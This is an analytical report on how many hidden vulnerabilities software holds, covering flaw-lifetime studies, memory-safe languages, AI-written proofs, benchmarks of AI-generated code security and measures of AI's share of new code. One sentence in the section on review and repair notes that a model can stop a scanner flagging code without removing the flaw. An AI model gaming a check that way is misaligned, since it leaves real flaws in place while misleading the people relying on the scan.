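Suppose the 1,000 hidden flaws are in 10 million lines of code, a latent density of 0.10 per thousand lines. Programmers then use AI to add 2 million lines a year at the same density, so λ is 200 flaws a year. If *b* stays at 0.1, after five years the code has doubled in size and contains about 1,390 hidden flaws. Density has fallen by 30%, to 0.07 per thousand lines, but attackers have 39% more flaws to look for.

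More generally, let ρ be the density of new code at the moment somebody writes it, and let *g* be the code's yearly growth rate. Dividing the stock by the size of the code gives a density *D* that changes as

dD/dt = ρg − (b + g)D

The right side has an extra *g* because growth spreads the existing flaws over more lines. Density settles at ρg/(b + g), while the stock of flaws keeps growing at the rate *g*. With *b* = 0.1 and growth of 10% a year, latent density settles at half the density of new code. Faster growth brings it closer to the density of new code, because more of the code is too new for searchers to have cleaned it.

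### What the ages of real flaws show

If *b* is constant, the ages at which people find flaws should follow an exponential distribution, with many young flaws and steadily fewer old ones. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tested this in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), using eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They collected 5,914 CVEs they could link to a fix, looked up when programmers had last changed the lines around each fix, and used a weighted average of those dates to estimate when the flaw was introduced. On 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known, this method overestimated the lifetime by 117 days on average. Errors for individual flaws often exceeded two years, so the researchers relied only on averages of at least 20 flaws.

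The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years. An exponential distribution fitted well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. Taken at face value, this implies a *b* of 0.24 a year. Projects differed a lot. The average was 758 days (*b* = 0.48) for Chromium, the code base behind Google's Chrome browser, and 3,169 days (*b* = 0.12) for the network tool tcpdump.

But 0.24 is probably too high. If the yearly inflow of flaws grows at a rate *r*, young flaws are overrepresented among those available to find, and the ages of found flaws follow an exponential distribution with rate *b* + *r* instead of *b*. If the inflow doubles every six years, *r* is 0.12 and *b* would be only about 0.13. The estimate is also biased upward because programmers delete some code before anyone notices its flaws, and because no flaw can be older than its project.

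That last limit may also explain why lifetimes have been rising. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average increased by about 43 days per year. They thought the more likely explanation was that new flaws were arriving at least as fast as people fixed old ones, while the code aged. If programmers had instead been adding fewer flaws while searchers worked through the old ones, the distribution of lifetimes should have changed shape, but it remained exponential as its average grew.

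OpenBSD fits the model less well. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed 140 vulnerabilities through fifteen versions over 7.5 years and determined by hand when each entered the code. The first version already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which would put a constant *b* at about 0.19. However, the exponential models failed their tests. Of seven reliability models, only Musa's logarithmic model both fitted the data and predicted the next discovery acceptably.

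The logarithmic model suits software whose easiest flaws are found first. In such software, a single *b* exaggerates how quickly old code gets safer, because the remaining flaws are harder to find. Ozment and Schechter estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the original flaws, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the formula has no upper limit. They also had no record of how hard people had searched, so part of the decline could reflect waning interest in OpenBSD.

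Their data also make it hard to estimate λ from the amount of new code. For versions at least four years old, the flaws reported within four years of release ranged from 0 to 21 per million new or changed lines, and the amount of code did not correlate significantly with the number of flaws. Version 2.4, which introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, had the highest density. Security code like this may contain more vulnerabilities, or it may attract more people looking for them.

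In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 from Firefox. They concluded that both products had become more secure, but that newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. On average, flaws lasted less time in Firefox than in OpenBSD, yet Firefox's vulnerability density was almost ten times as high. Both results fit the model, because a high *b* can occur with an even higher inflow of flaws per line.

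The wide adoption of modern fuzzers by open-source projects around 2016 was a natural experiment with a jump in *b*. Fuzzers are programs that feed software generated inputs until something crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the average lifetime of flaws to rise as fuzzers found old ones, and then to drop. In the Linux data, though, memory-related flaws, the kind fuzzing is best suited to find, followed the same trend as all the others. One possible reason is that the tools kept improving. A researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019, and other people later found more with a different method. Another possible reason is that most of the 3,000 or so Linux bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller never got a CVE. If AI tools also improve in stages, the surge of 2026 could fade much more slowly than the one in the table.

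### Languages that prevent a class of flaws

We can reduce the stock of flaws either by finding and removing those already written or by lowering ρ. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, for example past the end of a buffer. C and C++ mostly rely on programmers to avoid these flaws, while memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin largely prevent them.

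The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left most of the old code alone. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these flaws also fell to an estimated 36 for 2024, despite a slight rise in 2023. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that their share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

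This could happen while most of the code was still memory-unsafe because, in the stock-and-flow model, cutting the inflow of one class of flaws lets its stock decay at the rate *b*. Google ran a simulation in which the code doubled every six years, flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, and programmers took ten years to switch languages for new code. In the simulation, memory-safety flaws fell well before the switch was complete, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown. The real decline was faster, perhaps because Google was also making its existing C and C++ code safer, so the switch may not account for all of it.

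Google also stated that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. It calculated these ratios from average lifetimes instead of counting flaws in old and new code, so the bias in the lifetimes also affects the ratios. If flaws decay exponentially with a lifetime of 4.1 years, density falls by a factor of e^(5/4.1), or 3.4, in five years. With the 2.5-year lifetime observed in Android and Chromium, the factor is 7.4. If the inflow of flaws had also been doubling every six years, the factors would be about 1.9 and 4.1. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on this calculation, because Google reported in 2021 that the density of Android's memory-safety bugs declined with the age of the code.

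Vander Stoep reported one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million. The team fixed the flaw, a buffer overflow in an image library, before release. He put the historical density for Android's C and C++ at around 1,000 per million lines. A single flaw is a tiny sample, but even if the true rate for Rust were five times higher, the C and C++ density would still be about 1,000 times as high. The C and C++ figure is harder to assess because Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google arrived at it, and it is about 150 times the average that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD for flaws of every kind.

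Rust doesn't prevent vulnerabilities unrelated to memory safety, such as the online shop's missing ownership check. Google cites an industry norm of 70% for the share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety. If Rust prevented all of those and left the rest unchanged, λ in the example would fall from 100 to 30, and the stock would eventually settle at 300 with *b* = 0.1. Rust may also reduce other mistakes, since Android developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. But changes can be withdrawn for reasons other than security flaws.

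### Machine-checked proofs

Developers can use a mathematical proof to rule out a class of flaws in existing code without rewriting it in another language. Such proofs used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

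The team started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed inputs to a library. A fuzzer can try only some possible inputs, so the team turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check.

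*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in the widely used library libexpat. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had already tested these libraries, so the bugs are direct evidence that flaws remain in well-tested code.

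In the model, a proof reduces the stock of one class of flaws to zero in the code it covers. It applies to one compiled version, so programmers must renew it whenever they change the code, or λ for that class becomes positive again. Coverage is also incomplete because a test program may reach only part of a library, and the proofs are for code compiled for RISC-V chips, whereas most servers and PCs use x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described what he believed to be the first published end-to-end, machine-checked proof for an ordinary Linux program on x86.

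A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification firm, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the hard part has shifted from constructing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. The specification "never crashes" is easy to reuse because it suits almost any program, but the shop's invoice page can show a customer someone else's invoice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break a program's own unwritten rules and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, somebody would have to write down each program's rules.

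### Whether to rewrite old code

If old code is safer because people have had time to find its flaws, AI could undo this by rewriting it. But AI could also replace old C with code in a safer language. A rewrite reduces the number of latent vulnerabilities only if the new code starts with a lower vulnerability density than the old code still has.

A million lines of C that originally had 1,000 vulnerabilities, 700 of them memory-safety flaws, would have about 294 left after five years if Google's factor of 3.4 is right. Rewriting the code in C at the same quality would bring the number back to 1,000. A Rust rewrite with no memory-safety flaws and the usual number of others would have 300, roughly the same as the old code. With the factor of 7.4, only about 135 old flaws are left, and the Rust version is clearly worse at first. With 1.9, about 526 are left, and the Rust version is clearly better.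 Even when the numbers are equal, the Rust version may be safer, because Google describes memory-safety flaws as more severe and more likely to be exploited than others.

Google concluded in 2024 that it did not need to rewrite all its memory-unsafe code and recommended making old and new code work together safely. It has replaced code selectively. For example, Chromium's engineers switched to Rust versions of the components that read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, a sensible choice because those components handle data from any website. Modifying old code in place is also risky. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large study of how flaws enter code, found that developers often introduce them during maintenance.

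The effect of one rewrite fades as searchers go through the new code, but continual rewriting keeps the code permanently young. If the total size stays constant and *g* is now the rate at which programmers replace lines, latent density again settles at ρg/(b + g). The table gives the result as a percentage of ρ:

| Replacement rate *g* per year | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.24 | *b* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
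| 0.05 | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 51% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 91% | 81% | 50% |

OpenBSD was near the low end of this range. At least 61% of its lines were unchanged after 7.5 years, which implies that new and altered lines diluted the old code by no more than about 7% a year. If a similar project raised its replacement rate from 0.07 to 1.0, its density would eventually be about 2.2 times as high at *b* = 0.1 and 3.6 times as high at *b* = 0.24. To offset this, ρ would have to fall by the same factor. Controlled tests are needed to measure how much ρ differs between AI-written and human code.

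Faster searching can also make up for faster rewriting. At *b* = 1.0, new code takes about 15 months to become 3.4 times safer, compared with five years at 0.24. Density depends only on ρ and the ratio of *g* to *b*, so if AI makes both rewriting and searching ten times faster, density stays the same. But programmers would then write ten times as many flaws a year, and searchers would find ten times as many for makers to repair.

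## Controlled tests of the security of AI-written code

Forecasting vulnerability density requires a ratio from these tests, *r*, which is the density of flaws in AI-written code divided by the density in human-written code for similar tasks. If *r* is 1, AI changes only the amount of code. If *r* is 2, AI-written code starts with twice as many flaws per line as human-written code. Hardly any studies measure *r* directly. Most measure how often a model writes insecure code on tasks that researchers chose because they are easy to get wrong.

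Researchers test the security of AI-written code with benchmarks and user trials. In a benchmark, they give models a fixed set of programming tasks and check the resulting code for flaws. Benchmarks are easy to repeat whenever a new model appears, but they rarely include human programmers. In a user trial, some people program with an assistant and others without, and the researchers compare their code. This gives a human baseline, though often from only a few dozen people, and the result depends on which suggestions people accept as well as on what the model writes.

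### Early tests

The best-known early benchmark is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) by Pearce and colleagues. They tested GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, on 89 scenarios in C, Python and the hardware language Verilog. They checked the output mostly with CodeQL, a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns without running the program, and found vulnerabilities in around 40% of it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) still quotes that figure, although the figure describes the 2021 version of Copilot.

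Two user trials had conflicting results. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a string. Those with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C. Students with an assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

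Differences in the tasks and outcome measures explain much of the gap. Encrypting a string safely depends mostly on knowing which method to use, so one bad suggestion can determine whether the answer is secure. Perry's team graded whole answers as secure, partly secure or insecure. The shopping list task involved no such choice, and its flaws were memory mistakes, which students often make without help. Sandoval's team counted individual bugs, so an assistant's mistakes could replace some of the students' own. Even within one generation of assistants, *r* probably differed between kinds of flaw.

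*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a trial in which freelance developers wrote Java code with or without Copilot. The researchers told the control group not to use AI but could not guarantee that everyone complied. Any hidden use would reduce the measured difference between the two groups.

### Veracode's series

The security firm Veracode gives models 80 short tasks, each of which has a secure and an insecure solution. In the 2025 edition, more than 100 models produced insecure code 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The failure rate in the latest edition, from July 2026, was 44%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, failing 32% of the tasks, and six of the eleven newly tested models failed 47% to 50% of them.

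The pass rates behind these averages vary widely by type of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives rates of 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. The rate was only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's input as code in other people's browsers, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries. The same models would average 49% on an equal mix of the four types, 61% with twice as many tasks of the two easy types as of the two hard ones, and 37% with those proportions reversed.

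Veracode's average pass rate of 56% covers four rounds of testing and more than 100 models, so new models can hardly move it. Its flatness is therefore weak evidence for Veracode's view that security has stalled. Individual developers' scores did change. In October 2025, Veracode (2025) reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 49% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's best score was 68% and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. If each model tries each of the 80 tasks once, chance alone typically moves a score by about five points. OpenAI's four-point drop could easily be chance, while Anthropic's 13-point rise suggests, but does not establish, a real improvement.

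Veracode tests models on their own, without the ability to run their code or look at the rest of a project, and its instructions don't mention security. Besides scoring security, it checks syntax, and almost all the code passes. Code with valid syntax may still not do its job, so a program can look secure because it leaves out the risky feature.

### Testing function and security together

Newer benchmarks address this by running the code. In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) had models write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks across six programming languages, then ran functional tests and expert-written exploits against the programs. The exploits worked on about half of the programs by early-2025 models that passed the functional tests.

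*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to coding agents, which can explore a project, edit its files and run its tests. The researchers started with 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages and removed the flawed code at three scales: the function, the whole file, or a large part of the project. The agent received a description of what the missing code should do, with no mention of security. Hidden tests checked whether the replacement worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

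Five of the six agents each produced working code on about 90% of the 450 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. On 44% of the tasks, at least one agent produced code that was both working and secure.

These scores don't show that agents are worse than people. Every task comes from a place where human programmers had already made the mistake, so the original human code would score zero, and nobody knows how other programmers would do with the same instructions. Security experts who examined failed attempts also found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, which should happen less with new software.

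Agents did best on memory-safety tasks, producing working, secure code 34.3% of the time. The usual defence against memory-safety flaws is a local check, such as making sure that data fits in a buffer, which a careful programmer adds anyway. The rate was only 18.3% on access control and 0.7% on tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information. Those tasks require a decision about who may see what, which the task descriptions didn't include. The missing ownership check in the online shop is this kind of flaw.

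In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of models' failure to write secure code comes from missing information. They removed security-relevant code from 51 open-source projects and asked six models to rewrite it in 145 tasks. When the models saw only the surrounding file, 56.9% of their answers worked and 12.6% both worked and were secure. When they also saw the project's relevant safeguards, the share that was both rose to 24.8% overall, and from 2.0% to 17.6% for access control. Agents could look for the safeguards themselves but came across them in only 27% to 36% of runs, and only 9% of their searches mentioned a security concept.

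Insecure code already in a project can also lead a model to write more of it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on identical tasks in C and C++ projects where similar code elsewhere was either secure or insecure. The share of secure answers was on average 35.4% lower with the insecure examples. In a separate set of web tasks, where the existing applications were unrelated to the new one, insecure applications lowered the share by only 3.4%. The same agent may therefore write safer code in a secure project than in an insecure one, and *r* may depend on the project as well as the model. But people copy nearby code too, and without a human comparison group we can't tell whether insecure surroundings raise *r* or just raise the vulnerability density of both AI and human code.

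### Whether better models write safer code

Veracode found little connection between capability and security. Large models passed 53% of the tasks, and medium and small ones passed 51%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, passed 56%, compared with 51% for the rest. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a user trial with 159 freelance developers, found no significant security benefit from the paid version of Google's Gemini over the free one.

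Sun and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which newer generations of models wrote fewer vulnerabilities. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 prompts and counted the findings of two scanners. Opus 4.8 averaged 0.82 findings per prompt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.03. But Sonnet 5 averaged 1.44, worse than the older Sonnet 4.6 at 1.09.

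The type of flaw may explain part of the conflict. Wu and colleagues argue that agents currently secure code as a side effect of writing it well, which would help with buffer checks but do little to enforce unstated rules about who may see what. If they are right, *r* should fall for memory errors as agents become more capable but stay high for access control, and the average will depend on what kind of software people build. I give this more weight than Veracode's flat average because Yu and colleagues found the same split in older models.

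Sun and colleagues ran the newest models in any of these tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on their 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks. Both models wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure. These tasks can't show how the two models compare with human programmers.

### Security prompts, second reviews and repair

Wu and colleagues reran four agents with one added sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The share of answers that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, with little change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only about one percentage point. A security reminder tested by Yu and colleagues raised the secure share by 1.3 points.

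The difference probably comes from what the models could see and do. Yu's models saw only one file before answering, and experts judged that this file and the task description revealed the security requirement in only 38 of the 145 tasks. A reminder can't supply a rule that is in another file. Wu's agents could read the rest of the project and test their work. If a vendor added such a reminder to its agent's default instructions, *r* could drop for all its users at once, and estimates from models tested without the reminder could then be too high.

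More specific prompts help more. Surikov cites a method by Kharma and colleagues that tells the model how to avoid the relevant type of flaw, which cut vulnerabilities by 94.5% on a standard set of prompts. To use this method in ordinary work, someone would first have to know which flaw to expect.

When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A second model might catch some of the rest, since different models fail on different tasks. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the best of six agents succeeded on 113 tasks, but at least one of the six produced a secure solution on 198. A reviewer choosing among their answers could reach 198 only by recognising the secure one every time.

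Surikov had a second model review each program and the first model rewrite it, then measured the combined effect. Scanner findings fell by 42% on average, or by 57% when the model also received the scanners' original findings. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding. The 57% is probably too optimistic, because Surikov used the same scanners to check the repairs, and a model can stop a scanner from flagging code without removing the flaw.

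### Why a failure rate is not a density

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 samples of 50 lines each, and 45 of the samples have one flaw each. That is 45 flaws in 5,000 lines, or 9 per thousand. By comparison, the best results in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a study of AI-written files on GitHub, work out to 0.6 to 1.1 scanner findings per thousand lines.

The figure of 9 flaws per thousand lines depends on the choice of tasks, because every sample in the benchmark contains an opportunity for a security mistake. Benchmarks don't measure how common those opportunities are in ordinary code. If only one in fifty ordinary pieces of code contained one, the same model with the same failure rate would produce 0.18 such flaws per thousand lines.

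It also depends on the length of the samples. Wu and colleagues' agents did about as well on security when they rebuilt a large part of a project as when they filled in a function. Suppose 70% of the answers contain the tested flaw at every scale, and that the agents write as many lines as the researchers removed:

| Code removed | Average lines | Tested flaws per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 155 | 4.5 |
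| File | 1,782 | 0.39 |
| Large part of the project | 4,120 | 0.17 |

The failure rate is the same in every row, but the density varies by a factor of 27. None of these densities is the true one, because the tests check for one known vulnerability and don't count any others in the new code.

Scanner errors are another problem. Yu and colleagues compared scanners with working exploits and found that the two methods disagreed on 36.8% of the working samples. On code whose status was known, the scanners missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the repaired ones. These error rates are tolerable when most samples are vulnerable, but among 1,000 functions of which 10 are vulnerable, they would give about 8 correct alarms and 129 false ones. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, much of which is unrelated to the flaws in question, but even at 1%, false alarms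 would outnumber correct ones.

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write nine scripts in total and asked Claude Code to list at most five vulnerabilities in each. It listed 45, the maximum, so the count mainly reflects the limit and might have been higher without it. The study also had no human-written scripts for comparison.

### Studies that come close to *r*

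The nearest thing to a measurement of *r* is by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public projects. For each one, they gave several models its name, inputs and written description, and had them write their own version. They then ran the scanner Semgrep on all the versions. Their totals give two ratios, one per function and one per line:

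| Language | Model | Findings per function, AI ÷ human | Findings per line, AI ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Python | DeepSeek-Coder | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Python | Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Java | GPT-3.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Java | DeepSeek-Coder | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Java | Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| C | gpt-oss | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| C | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| C | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.6 | 1.3 |

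In C, code from all three models had fewer findings per function than human code but more per line, because its functions were much shorter. For example, gpt-oss's code had 48,222 findings and the human code had 58,061, a ratio of 0.83. But gpt-oss's functions averaged 14.5 lines and the human ones 26.4, so the ratio per line is 0.83 × 26.4/14.5, or 1.5. Since *r* is a ratio of densities, it corresponds to the per-line ratio, and a forecaster has to multiply it by the number of lines the AI actually writes. Multiplying 1.5 by the number of lines a person would have needed overstates the total by about 80%.

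The ratios are probably too high for current models. GPT-3.5 and the two coding models are old, and Improta and colleagues never tested whether the functions worked. They suspect the AI versions are shorter partly because they omit error handling and unusual cases, which would mean the human and AI functions did not do the same job. The human functions also came from published projects, where people had time to find and fix some flaws, while the AI versions were first drafts. A fair test would compare first drafts of both.

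The results also depend on which severity levels are counted. If we count only the findings in C that Semgrep rated as critical or as errors, gpt-oss has 5,941 and the human code has 13,565. The ratio of gpt-oss's findings per line to those in the human code falls from 1.5 to 0.8, so the gpt-oss code looks safer. In Java, the same filter makes GPT-3.5 look worse, with 7.3 times as many findings as the human functions.

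Improta and colleagues argue that the scanner's false alarms cancel out because they affect all authors equally. That holds only if false alarms rise in proportion to real flaws. Suppose human code has 1 real flaw per thousand lines, AI code has 2, and the scanner adds 5 false alarms to each. The scanner then reports 6 and 7, a ratio of 1.17 instead of 2. Adding the same number of false alarms to both pulls *r* towards 1, whether its true value is above or below 1.

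The same researchers tested one much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its answers and 22.7% of the human ones, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio was 1.8 in Python, 1.3 in Java and 1.2 in C, though the Java difference was not statistically significant. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C, so it matters much less here whether findings are counted per function or per line. But the researchers had selected tasks on which at least two of the older models did badly, which probably inflates the ratio for any model with similar weaknesses.

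In real projects, by contrast, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found fewer scanner alerts in AI-written code than in human-written code. The rates were 10.04 and 13.56 per thousand lines, a ratio of 0.74, although the alerts cover more than security. From these results, a range for *r* of about 0.7 to 2 seems reasonable for current models in ordinary use. This range is a judgement, and the higher ratios in the table show that a poor model in an unsuitable language can fall well above it.

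A better estimate would require a trial that gives ordinary programming tasks to both people and current agents, with reviewers who search all the code equally hard without knowing who wrote it. The trial would have to be large. If human code has one flaw per thousand lines and the reviewers find every flaw, the trial would need about 80,000 lines from each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an *r* of 1.5 from an *r* of 1 with statistical significance.

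## Observations of AI-written code in real repositories

Controlled tests can estimate *r*, but they can't show how much code people now produce with AI. Suppose programmers with AI write *m* times as many lines as they would without it, and AI writes a share *s* of those lines. Compared with a world without AI, the introduction rate changes by a factor of

m(1 − s + sr)

If AI writes half the code, people produce 50% more code overall, and *r* is 1.5, the factor is 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.75), or about 1.9. Evidence on these numbers comes from repositories, the folders where programmers keep a project's code and its history.

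### How much code AI writes

Companies report the highest shares of AI-written code. Google said that AI was writing about half of its new code by early 2026. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it. Both companies sell AI coding tools, but at least one customer has a similar share. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that labels its AI-written pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for merging into a project. By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests had the label. The researchers could not see how the company applied the label, so the 90% may include changes that people partly wrote.

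Figures for public code are much lower. Many coding agents sign their work, for example by adding themselves as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes). In early 2026, Claude Code's signature was on more than 4% of public GitHub commits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub repositories by 21 February 2026. An earlier estimate, in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), was 15% to 19% of projects in October 2025. Most recently, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests in the open repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects.

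Much of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. A repository can count as using agents after a handful of signed commits, so agents may have written far less than 29% of the code even if 29% of repositories use them. The 4% figure covers commits from one tool, and commits tend to be larger when AI helps write them. If 4% of commits are AI-written and each is twice as long as the others, AI writes nearly 8% of the lines. Counting signatures also misses a lot of AI-written code, because programmers can easily switch them off and Copilot's inline suggestions never leave one. On the other hand, the only evidence of agent use in some repositories is a file of instructions for agents, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that such a file does not prove an agent wrote any particular line.

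Classifiers guess from the code itself whether AI wrote it, so they don't need signatures. Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained one on Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US. The estimate is for the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Agents that sign their work hardly existed then.

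Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) covered more languages with a weaker classifier in *AI Code in the Wild*. They combined five detectors, mostly designed for ordinary text, and tested the combination on 40,000 human-written files from 2008 to 2010 and 40,000 files written by eleven AI models. The combined detector classified 71.8% of the files correctly. In the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, the share of files it labelled as AI-written ranged from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript.

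The published error rates imply that this classifier also labels about 29% of human-written files as AI-written, so it would report about 29% even for a project with no AI code. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the TypeScript figure from 45% to 39% and makes the Java figure negative, so the error rates must be different on real projects. The same paper reports that AI contributed 60% to 68% throughout 2022, but humans probably wrote most of that code, since GitHub launched Copilot only in June of that year.

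None of these figures measures *s* for all new software. The signature counts are too low, and the 90% comes from a company that gave its programmers unlimited access to AI tools. Across the industry in 2026, *s* could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to well over half.

### How much more code people produce

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

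Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. However, the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. They regard this company as a best case for AI adoption.

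The number of flaws depends more on lines of code than on pull requests. In the less cautious of the researchers' models, lines changed per developer rose by a factor of about 2.2. The company's whole code base grew from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026, a growth rate *g* of about 0.24 per year. In the earlier model of a growing code base, if *b* is also 0.24, latent density would settle at half the density of new code.

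Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a far larger increase in lines and a far smaller one in finished software. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from one year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. After adopting autocomplete and both interactive and autonomous agents, developers produced:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
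|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Multiplying flaws by 17.3 would almost certainly overestimate the total. The gains were larger for less active developers, so total code grew by less than the average gain suggests. Much of the extra code also never reached users. Releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps increased in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps did not increase in any of them.

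Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. Somebody has to review code, combine it and decide when to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, where 0 would mean no substitution. If 1% more code, with no extra reviewing, yields 0.5% more finished work, then in their model even an unlimited supply of code would raise finished work by only 26%.

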